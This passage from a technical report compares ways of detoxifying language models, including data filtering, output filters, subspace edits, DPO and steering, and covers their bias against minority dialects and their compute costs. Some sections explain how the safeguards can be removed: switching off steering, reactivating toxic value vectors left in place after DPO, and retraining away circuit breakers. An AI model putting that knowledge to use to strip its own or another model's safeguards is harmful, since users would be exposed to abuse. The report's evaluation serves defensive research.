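| Untreated, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

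The model trained with the strictest filter had about the same overall loss as a model a third of its size, and it did worse than the smaller model on LAMBADA. The team saw no sign of overfitting, which happens when a model memorises too small a corpus, so the narrower range of the remaining text may matter more than its quantity. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and Longpre and colleagues found that books score high for profanity, so a strict filter may remove the kind of prose LAMBADA tests.

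Filtering is partly meant to raise the loss on toxic text, which rose from 2.62 to 3.52, making perplexity two and a half times as high. But the loss also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.27 on Wikipedia, increasing perplexity by 19% and 31%. The mildest filter had a much better trade-off. It raised these two losses by only 0.03 and 0.06, and still cut the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.63.

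Strict filtering also made toxicity harder to recognise from the model's representations. The F1 score of the classifier that PPLM trains on them fell from 0.78 to 0.73. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the toxic texts and raises few false alarms. SASA and activation steering use the same information, so strict filtering may weaken them.

Readers would have noticed little of this damage in the models' own writing. Human raters gave every version an average of 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 for comprehensibility and for grammar. Average scores for consistency with the prompt ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the untreated model. The damage appeared when the models had to predict text written by people, an ability that matters for any system that has to interpret what its users write.

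Output control can make text worse too, and how much worse varies greatly between models. In *UniDetox* (2025), GPT-2 XL's output had a perplexity of 69.3 with DExperts at one fixed strength, while OPT 6.7B's output had a perplexity of only 25.9 at the same strength. The DeepMind results come from one architecture and one corpus, so the size of the damage may not carry over to other models.

### False alarms after detoxification

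The DeepMind team asked 49 annotators to judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The annotators read 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three people judged each one. The team included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The methods also reduced toxicity according to the annotators, in roughly the same order as according to Perspective.

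The agreement did not hold for the texts with the highest scores. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. They included a tasting note for a pale ale (0.90), an offer of double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95) and an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+" (0.81).

Successful detoxification raises the share of a classifier's alarms that are false, partly because fewer toxic texts remain to be flagged. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 80 of those and 9 harmless ones, so about a tenth of its alarms are false. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic continuations, it flags 4 of them and 10 harmless ones, so 71% of its alarms are false. These false alarms make it impossible to tell from the score whether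 the model has improved further. A fall in the probability of toxicity from 0.02 to 0.01 may mean only that the model has stopped writing about a harmless subject that the classifier wrongly flags.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), a study of weight editing, shows the same pattern, although it concerns unsafe answers in general. Before an edit to Qwen2-7B, a safety classifier flagged 84 English answers as unsafe, and human annotators flagged 88. After the edit, the classifier flagged 7 and the annotators 3. The two agreed on 96% of answers both times, but at least four of the seven answers the classifier flagged after the edit were false positives.

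Words for minority groups are common in the continuations that Perspective flagged, meaning those it scored above 0.5. In the untreated DeepMind model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of flagged ones. With the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

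The filter had removed many of the other reasons for a high score, so this one made up more of the total. The percentages do not show that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often or with more hostility. But a developer who kept trying to lower the score would largely be teaching the model to avoid the word.

Human ratings are a better standard than Perspective's scores, but they are not fully reliable. The annotators' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instructions left it unclear whether to count neutral reports of war, quotations of abuse, or rudeness towards Nazis as toxic. The work can also be hard on annotators, 62% of whom said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

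### Text by and about minority groups

Filtering made the model worse at predicting text about some groups than others. The DeepMind team measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The untreated model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but the largest increase after it. The filters therefore created new gaps rather than just widening existing ones, even on encyclopedia text that is hardly toxic.

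Filtering raised the model's loss more on tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, than on tweets in English typical of white Americans. The untreated model already predicted the African American English tweets less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77.

The untreated model was trained on little text in the dialect, which is scarce in the web text behind C4 and became scarcer when C4's makers applied their word list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counted documents in C4 with and without that filter. Without it, a classifier labelled 0.11% of the documents as African American English. The word list removed 37% of those, compared with 8% of all documents. The classifier is imprecise, since native speakers who checked samples found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. Not all of the removal was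 a loss to these speakers, who considered many of the removed texts stereotyped or inappropriate.

The gap in automatic toxicity scores between dialects probably reflects Perspective's bias more than the model's behaviour. With tweets as prompts, DeepMind's strictest data filter cut the automatically scored probability of toxicity from 0.72 to 0.22 for African American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for white-aligned English. But human ratings of 100 continuations in each group showed no clear difference between the dialects, either before filtering (0.11 and 0.10) or after it (0.02 and 0.04).

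Methods that control the output have the same weakness. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, an output filter that kept the best of ten samples, and further training on harmless text. It tested the results on tweets in African American English and on versions with the same meaning in white-aligned English, so any difference came from the dialect. It also collected harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

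PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. GeDi's bias grew as its guidance got stronger. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English without guidance, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. The last figure exaggerates the harm, because perplexity rises sharply when a method gives even a few of the actual words a probability near zero. Perplexity was nearly infinite at GeDi's recommended strength, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

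Their human ratings are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the quality of the text was consistently lower after prompts in African American English. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones. One GeDi continuation reads "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The raters may not have known the dialect well, which would weaken the test. Xu and colleagues find the same problem in the people who label toxicity data.

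They trace the bias to those labels. Annotators who do not know African American English mistake it for rudeness, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. It also learns to treat the names of minority groups this way. Every method that uses the classifier then steers the model away from both. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for instance, would discuss Christianity but not Islam. If they are right, better labels would reduce the harm, whichever method the developer uses.

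### How average loss can hide the harm

Xu and colleagues did not report perplexity for their output filter because the filter does not change the model's word probabilities, which determine perplexity. But the crowdworkers rated the filtered text as less fluent than GPT-2's, and worse after prompts in African American English.

The problem remains even if researchers count the filter as part of the model, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves. Suppose the filter accepts every text that its classifier approves and accepts any other text with a small probability ε. If the model writes text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the filtered system returns it with probability

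*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*,

where *c*(*x*) is the chance that the filter accepts *x*, either 1 or ε, and *Z* is the average of *c* over everything the model writes. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least ε, *p*′(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε)/*n*.

If the filter rejects 99% of flagged samples, ε is 0.01 and −ln ε is 4.61. The filter then adds at most 0.23 to the loss per token for a text of 20 tokens, and less than 0.01 for a text of 500. The bound holds no matter how biased the classifier is, because the filter penalises each text only once and the loss per token averages that penalty over the whole text.

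A model might write about actresses in 10% of its texts. If a classifier flags all of these texts and the filter lets 1% of them through, their share of the output falls to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.1%. The system now almost never writes about actresses, but its loss on a 500-token article about one has barely changed.

The DeepMind team calculated that an output filter that keeps the best of four samples would raise the loss on the Wikipedia sentences by no more than 0.13 for any group, with only small differences between groups. Such small differences are weak evidence against bias, although a large gap would be good evidence of it. The same caution applies to data filters, because a second model trained on the filtered output of the first could learn the same omissions with the same small rise in loss. To find such omissions, researchers have to count what the system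 writes about each group or ask people to judge it.

### Evidence from current systems

No one seems to have repeated the DeepMind experiment on a current model, and an exact repeat will be impossible once Perspective closes. Li and colleagues came close when they steered models trained with and without toxic posts, but they reported no results by dialect. Recent steering tests, such as those on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in *GAPS* (2026), measure toxicity, perplexity and MMLU scores, which can all look good even when the model handles one group's text worse.

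Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more under-represented. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

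A developer who combines a data filter with an output filter could exclude the same groups twice. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and outputs for harm, on the same web sentences. The word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Most of the systems also flagged sentences that mentioned women more often than those that mentioned men.

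The rates are so high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one data filter had flagged. The audit also does not separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of the sentence's topic. C4's list consists largely of sexual terms, so some of the difference may come from pornography that mentions these groups. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the data filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary text.

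Better classifiers would help, but progress has been uneven. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on texts that look alike but differ in purpose, such as a slur used as an insult and the same word used with pride. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

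Rewriting toxic text may distort a corpus less than deleting it. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) examined how deleting toxic tweets changes the content of a collection. The researchers projected ten toxic directions out of the tweets' embeddings so that a change in tone alone would not count. Deleting the tweets still shifted the content, and shifted it more than rewriting them politely did. The researchers did not train a language model on the result, so the effect on a model is unknown.

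There appears to be no published test of subspace edits such as ProFS and GLOSS on dialects or on text about minority groups, but there is reason to expect a problem. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained linear classifiers on the representations of nine recent models, and these distinguished African American English from standard English with at least 99% accuracy. Dialect therefore has its own direction in these models. If the toxic directions overlap with it, projecting them out will also remove part of the dialect. Yang also found that current models, including GPT-5.5, reason less well when a question is in African American English, so this damage would add to an existing disadvantage.

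Changing a model's representations can also help speakers of African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), activation steering made six models less likely to continue the dialect in standard English, while largely preserving their fluency in standard English. But the steered models still chose the dialect's continuation only 50% to 66% of the time. To check a subspace edit, a developer could measure perplexity on both versions of the paired tweets that Xu and colleagues used, before and after the edit, and ask speakers of the dialect to judge the edited model's replies.

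## What each method leaves in the model

A toxicity score measures what a model writes while its safeguard is working, but not what it would write if someone switched the safeguard off or trained the model further, as anyone can with an open model. We can also ask whether a classifier could still read toxicity from the model's representations, whether the model would still write toxic text without the safeguard, and how much further training would bring that text back. The answers can differ. For example, a classifier can easily read toxicity from BERT's embeddings, although developers rarely use BERT to write text.

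Decoding-time guidance and activation steering do not change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can turn the safeguard off and restore the model's full toxicity without retraining. This is acceptable for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, because its users see only guided or steered output.

### Gender bias that survived its removal

Subspace removal changes the representations, or the weights that produce them, so it more plausibly removes something from the model. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for gender bias than for toxicity.

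Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They took the 500 words that had been most biased towards "he" and the 500 most biased towards "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. When they clustered the 1,000 vectors into two groups without using labels, the groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

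The bias survives because the projection hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned towards "she" before the projection. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure bias but does not contain all of it. Toxicity could survive in the same way. After a developer deletes the main toxic direction, insults may stay close to one another because they also share subjects, spelling and punctuation.

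An obvious response is to remove more directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to recognise gender bias in word vectors, removed the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. But a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this because their method, iterative nullspace projection, targets only linear classifiers. They also found that gender information was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, whereas ProFS and GLOSS remove at most 14 from a layer.

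### What linear erasure guarantees

Which directions the developer removes matters more than how many. *LEACE* proves that two classes have the same average representation if and only if no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor computes *b* + *w* · *x* from a representation *x*. The proof covers every convex loss, including the log loss that language models use. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

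For one half of the proof, because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average representation. If both classes have the same average, the predictor gives the same output at both averages, so always guessing that output would do at least as well. For the other half, if the averages differ, giving a constant predictor a small weight along the difference lowers its log loss, so the constant guess was not the best.

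With two classes, a developer can therefore block linear prediction by removing a single direction, the difference between the averages. The LEACE method does this with a slanted projection that changes the representations as little as possible. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects them, and then reverses the rescaling. After LEACE was applied to BERT's embeddings of short biographies, linear classifiers did no better than chance at predicting the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

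ProFS and GLOSS give no such guarantee, because they use SVD, which picks the direction with the largest sum of squared differences. Suppose two toxic passages differ from their harmless partners by (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The average difference is (0, 1), so LEACE would remove that direction. The squares add up to 18 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second, so SVD picks (1, 0). After that direction is removed, the averages still differ by 1 along the second coordinate, and a linear classifier can use that difference. Squaring ignores sign, which is why swapped labels don't affect ProFS and also why the method can miss the difference between the averages.

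ProFS also deliberately protects the average harmless embedding, *μ*, so a classifier could still use any difference between toxic and harmless text along *μ*.

### Toxic points on both sides of zero

Perfect linear erasure can still leave toxicity fully detectable by a nonlinear classifier. Suppose one coordinate measures how formal a comment is. Half of the toxic comments are crude abuse at −2, the other half are pseudo-scholarly contempt at +2, and all the harmless comments are at 0. Toxic and harmless comments both average 0, so LEACE erases nothing.

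Linear prediction fails on these comments, as the theorem implies. If the two classes are equally common, a constant guess of 50% has a log loss of 0.69. If the predicted logit of "toxic" is instead *x* itself, the loss is 0.13 for the toxic comments at +2, 2.13 for those at −2 and 0.69 for the harmless ones, which averages 0.91. A logit of −*x* gives the same average. Yet distance from zero separates the classes perfectly, since it is 2 for every toxic comment and 0 for every harmless one.

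A language model could compute that distance. The formula

max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, −*x* − 1)

equals 1 for both kinds of toxic comment and 0 for the harmless ones. It needs only two activations, and a feed-forward network has thousands. So later layers could recover information that no linear probe on an earlier layer would find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

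The theorem does not cover accuracy either. A single threshold that labels everything above 1 as toxic classifies all the harmless comments and half of the toxic ones correctly, which is 75% overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank examples better than chance even when the averages are equal. If two thirds of the toxic comments were at +1 and the rest at −2, they would still average 0, but a random toxic comment would outrank a random harmless one two thirds of the time.

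Equal averages across a whole collection can also hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be impossible to predict across all professions but still predictable among nurses. Suppose toxic comments are at +1 and harmless ones at −1 when they are about politics, and the reverse when they are about sport. If the four groups are the same size, both classes average 0, but a linear classifier applied only to the political comments makes no mistakes.

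Nonlinear erasure aims to close these gaps. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce a cleaned representation and another to rebuild the original from the cleaned representation and the concept's label. If the second network rebuilds the original perfectly and the cleaned representation is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept, and nothing else is lost. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for toxicity. For example, if 30% of comments about politics are toxic and 5% of comments about gardening are, a representation that keeps the topic must also keep some information about toxicity.

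Linear erasure may still be enough to change what a model writes, because language models seem to rely heavily on linear information. *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of Llama 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The paper leaves much narrower concepts to future work. If toxicity behaves like parts of speech, erasing it from every layer could disrupt toxic writing more thoroughly than ProFS does, since ProFS edits only the feed-forward networks of some layers.

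### DPO bypasses toxicity

Fine-tuning can make a model's output less toxic without removing the weights that promote toxicity, even though it updates all the weights. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 medium before and after fine-tuning with DPO. The model's average toxicity on provocative prompts, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the model, and the value vectors that promote obscenities were still there.

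These vectors were less active after DPO. A feed-forward network computes each value vector's activation by taking the dot product of the current representation and another vector, called a key, then applying a function that turns negative results into values near zero. Suppose the key is (1, 0) and the representation is (2, 1). The dot product is 2, so the toxic value vector contributes strongly to the output. If DPO moves the representation to (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5 and the vector contributes almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found that DPO consistently shifted representations in this way, through tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers.

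They confirmed this by making a few of the toxic vectors easier to activate again, without retraining. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. DPO had evidently left the toxic vectors in the model and taught it to avoid activating them.

Yang and colleagues, including Lee himself, later challenged part of this account. They found that the most toxic value vectors explain at most 24% of DPO's effect. In all four of their models, slightly more than half of the value vectors pushed the representation less towards toxicity after DPO, while the rest pushed it more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

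The table shows average Detoxify scores. For the last two columns, the researchers gave selected value vectors their post-DPO activations and left the rest of the original model unchanged. The last column covers vectors that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, including some that point away from toxicity and became more active.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic vectors | Vectors that pushed less towards toxicity |
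|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The reductions in the last column are large partly because the researchers chose only vectors whose changes lowered toxicity. The small reductions in the previous column are stronger evidence, and they agree with Duan and colleagues' finding that deleting the 500 most toxic vectors hardly lowers toxicity.

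The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee's reversal shows that making a few toxic vectors more active is enough to produce toxic text, but a model can also produce it without them. The studies disagree about how DPO suppresses toxicity, but they agree that the model can still produce toxic text afterward and that its weights hardly change.

### Deep ignorance

Filtering differs from all these methods because the model never learns from the discarded documents. The strongest evidence that the effect of filtering lasts comes from work on hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without documents about biological threats. They used a list of technical terms to flag about 8% of the documents. The strictest filter discarded all of these, while a milder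 one used a classifier to keep the harmless ones during the last stage of training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject. When the questions were multiple-choice, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%. The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject when they had to evaluate each possible answer without the others in the prompt.

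The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. The researchers report that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering also resisted retraining, about ten times better than a leading method for making a trained model forget.

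*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with circuit breaking, which, like subspace removal, changes a model's internal representations. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its representations of harmful text so that no information about the text remains in linear form. It matched filtering at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

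There appears to be no published test of whether the edits made by ProFS or GLOSS survive retraining, but the small size of the edit gives little reason to expect it. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, ProFS removes two directions from 4,096 value vectors in each of ten layers, or about 82,000 numbers in total. The edited weights do not contain the deleted numbers, so nobody can recover them by reversing the formula, but further training could produce replacements. If the original model is public, users can download that instead.

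When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passage, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack.

### Does the result carry over to toxicity?

A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them is unlikely to infer it. But toxicity is mostly a style, and a model can learn the elements of that style from harmless text. For example, many swearwords appear in novels, news reports and dictionaries.

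O'Brien and colleagues draw the same distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. This would explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that models trained on toxic posts were easier to steer away from toxicity.

They tested the idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily than they misled the unfiltered one. The results support their distinction, but the models were small and the experiment measured compliance rather than toxic language.

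In DeepMind's filtering experiment, the most strictly filtered model rarely wrote toxic text without a prompt, but it still continued many toxic prompts with toxic text. The model continues the style of the prompt, much as the filtered biology models used the passages they were given. The remaining training data may also have contained abuse that the filter missed.

Retraining a filtered model is probably also easier for toxicity than for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to restoring hazardous knowledge to be a shortage of good training text, which takes experts and money to produce. Toxic comments are free and plentiful, and Jigsaw's competitions published large labelled collections of them. Liu and colleagues needed only about 650 toxic comments to train a usable anti-expert for DExperts, but they started from a GPT-2 model that had already learned from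 unfiltered web text, so a filtered model might need more. No one seems to have measured how quickly a model trained on toxicity-filtered text learns to write abuse.

Some parts of toxicity resemble precise knowledge. A rare slur, or a code phrase used only on one extremist forum, may appear in few documents. Filtering could keep a model from learning such terms for as long as it kept the biology models from learning the material removed from their data. The model would then lack the vocabulary that a moderator is least likely to know, but it could still write common insults.

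### What the model needs toxicity for

Complete removal would also take away useful abilities. A model has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum, notice that a user is being threatened, or explain to an English learner why a phrase is offensive. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, strict filtering weakened recognition much more on text people wrote to fool classifiers than on ToxiGen's statements. Moderators need the most help with text written to fool classifiers.

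An encyclopedia article on the history of a slur teaches a model what the word means and why it hurts, so a training-data filter that kept such articles would do less damage to the model's ability to explain abuse than one that removed them.

Erasing toxicity from the representations conflicts more directly with other safeguards, because several of them detect toxicity in those same representations. SASA needs a boundary between toxic and harmless representations, activation steering needs accurate probes, and the gate that limits steering to toxic passages needs a classifier. If a developer erased toxicity so thoroughly that no classifier could find it, none of these would work on the cleaned representations. The model would also have trouble telling an abusive message from a friendly one, so it could not respond appropriately to either. Mistral 7B could still explain the origin of an obscenity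 after the ProFS edit. This ability is evidence that the edit is incomplete, but it also makes the model more useful.

Information in the prompt could make up for some of what filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that supplies it. A moderation team could similarly give a filtered model a glossary of slurs and the forum's rules. That might work for unfamiliar words, but it would probably help less with polite hatred, sarcasm or reclaimed slurs, because the model has to judge how people use the words and a glossary covers little of that.

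## What each method costs, and who can use it

Filtering requires the developer to score the corpus and train a model on what remains. Steering the output takes less work to set up, but most versions add computation for every word the model generates. Removing toxic directions takes little computation either to set up or to run, but only someone who has the model's weights can do it.

| Method | Labelled examples | Access | Extra work while the model writes | To change it later |
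|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | None with a ready-made classifier | Corpus, and the means to train | None | Train further or start again |
| Subspace edit (ProFS) | 50 to 500 pairs | Weights | None | Restore a saved copy and edit again |
| Activation steering | Thousands of statements | Internal representations | Almost none | Change the strength |
| PPLM | A collection of comments | Internal representations and gradients | Several forward and backward passes per word | Change the strength |
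| SASA | 2 million comments | Internal representations and logits | A score for each likely word | Change the strength |
| DExperts | 1,300 to 1.6 million comments | Logits | Two more models | Change the strength |
| RAD | 2 million comments | Logits | A reward model | Change the strength |
| TIDE | None with a ready-made classifier | Input embeddings | Dozens of trial completions per prompt | Change the stopping score |
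| Output filter | None with a ready-made classifier | Output only | Up to four whole texts in DeepMind's version | Change the threshold |

### Labelled data

Anyone can download a trained classifier such as Detoxify and use it to filter a corpus or a model's output without labelling anything, but they then rely on other people's judgments of what is toxic. Methods that learn from their own examples vary greatly in how many they need.

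ProFS needs the fewest preference pairs. In tests by Uppaal and colleagues on GPT-2 medium, ProFS with 50 pairs achieved 82% of the toxicity reduction it achieved with 500, while DPO with 50 pairs had almost no effect. ProFS results varied about four times as much from run to run with 50 pairs as with 500, which is a good reason to use 500 when they are available.

The pairs take some effort to make, however. The toxic passages were generated with PPLM, and at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, generating 500 passages of only 20 tokens each would take three and a half hours. Developers working in English can download the existing pairs, but they have to produce new ones if they work in another language or define toxicity differently.

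Labelling is also hard on the people who do it. DeepMind's annotators reported this even though the researchers had capped the share of texts with a Perspective score above 0.5 at 30%.

### Setting up

The DeepMind team trained each version of its model for about five days on 128 cores of Google's TPUs, which are chips for machine learning. That is roughly 15,000 core-hours per model. A developer who was going to train a model anyway would need this much computation with or without a filter, but comparing three filter thresholds, as DeepMind did, takes three training runs.

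Fine-tuning the guides for DExperts takes hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest expert took Liu and colleagues 14.5 hours and the largest anti-expert 1.6 hours, while the smallest pair took three hours in total. Fine-tuning on only about 650 comments took about three minutes.

A ProFS edit of GPT-2 medium took 16 seconds on one GPU, compared with 187 seconds for DPO on the same 500 pairs. Finding good settings takes longer than the edit, because the developer has to try different layers and different numbers of directions. Uppaal and colleagues ran 150 experiments with ProFS and DPO, which used about nine hours of GPU time, excluding evaluation.

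TIDE requires no training, but it has settings to tune for each model. For GPT-2, Saglam and Kalogerias tried 126 combinations of settings, using about 100 prompts that reliably led to toxic text.

### Running times

PPLM was very slow, taking Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for unmodified GPT-2. They therefore sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25. Sampling fewer continuations lowers both toxicity metrics, so PPLM looked better than it would have with 25.

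Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same GPU. Each figure is for one continuation of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Seconds | Multiple of the unmodified time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

The small guides reduced toxicity as well as the large ones and took little more than half the time, but the text was less fluent. GeDi was 92 times as fast as PPLM in this test. Krause and colleagues reported a factor of 30, so the ratio depends on the setup, but PPLM is too slow for most uses.

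The extra compute needed for reward-guided decoding depends on how many tokens the guide model processes. For each token the main model generates, Troshin and colleagues count one call to the guide for GeDi (counting its two codes as a single call), two for DExperts, one for the low-rank version of RAD and *k* for the full version, where *k* is the number of candidate tokens. With 20 candidates, the full version's guide processes 20 tokens for every token of output. In both versions of RAD, the guide can be much smaller than the main model. Troshin and colleagues used a version of TinyLlama, a small open model, to guide Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

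Ko and colleagues timed RAD and SASA over a whole test run. On GPT-2 Large, the run took 2.1 hours without guidance, 5.5 with RAD and 2.9 with SASA. On Llama 2 7B, the times were 2.9, 5.6 and 3.1 hours, so SASA added only 7%. However, the researchers did not optimise either method, and they left out RAD's reuse of earlier computations, which is one of its main advantages. SASA used the most memory on Llama, at 17.3 gigabytes, compared with 16.7 for RAD and 15.5 without guidance.

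TIDE is slower than RAD. On provocative prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE took an average of 9.0 seconds per prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.0 for RAD. A few prompts needed many more steps than the rest, which raised TIDE's average; its median was 3.3 seconds. With Qwen3-4B, TIDE averaged 2.9 seconds and RAD averaged 1.2.

TIDE does more computing than these times suggest. Each step on Llama requires 17 completions, one from the current embeddings and 16 from altered ones. At about three steps per prompt, the model generates more than 50 completions to produce one. The program runs each step's completions in parallel, so the user waits only a little longer, but a company serving many users at once would have less capacity for the others. At a temperature of 1, the method also averages over several completions for each altered prompt, which brings the total for GPT-2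 to about 160. On less provocative prompts, one step is usually enough.

An output filter requires more computation the more often its classifier rejects the model's texts. If the filter allows up to four attempts, the model writes an average of 1.1 texts when the classifier accepts 90% of them, and 3.4 when it accepts only 10%. The user also has to wait for a complete text, whereas a word-by-word method can show each word as soon as the model chooses it.

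### When guidance costs more than filtering

A rough calculation compares the compute each method needs for a larger model. The figures are this report's own estimates, not published measurements. They use the common rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on.

This example assumes a model with 7 billion parameters and a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The filter uses a classifier with 100 million parameters, and guidance uses two extra models, each as large as the main one. The subspace edit runs the main model on 1,000 passages of 50 tokens each.

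| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Score the corpus | 2 × 10⁸ × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Read the passages for a subspace edit | 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 50,000 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Run two guides, per generated token | 2 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |

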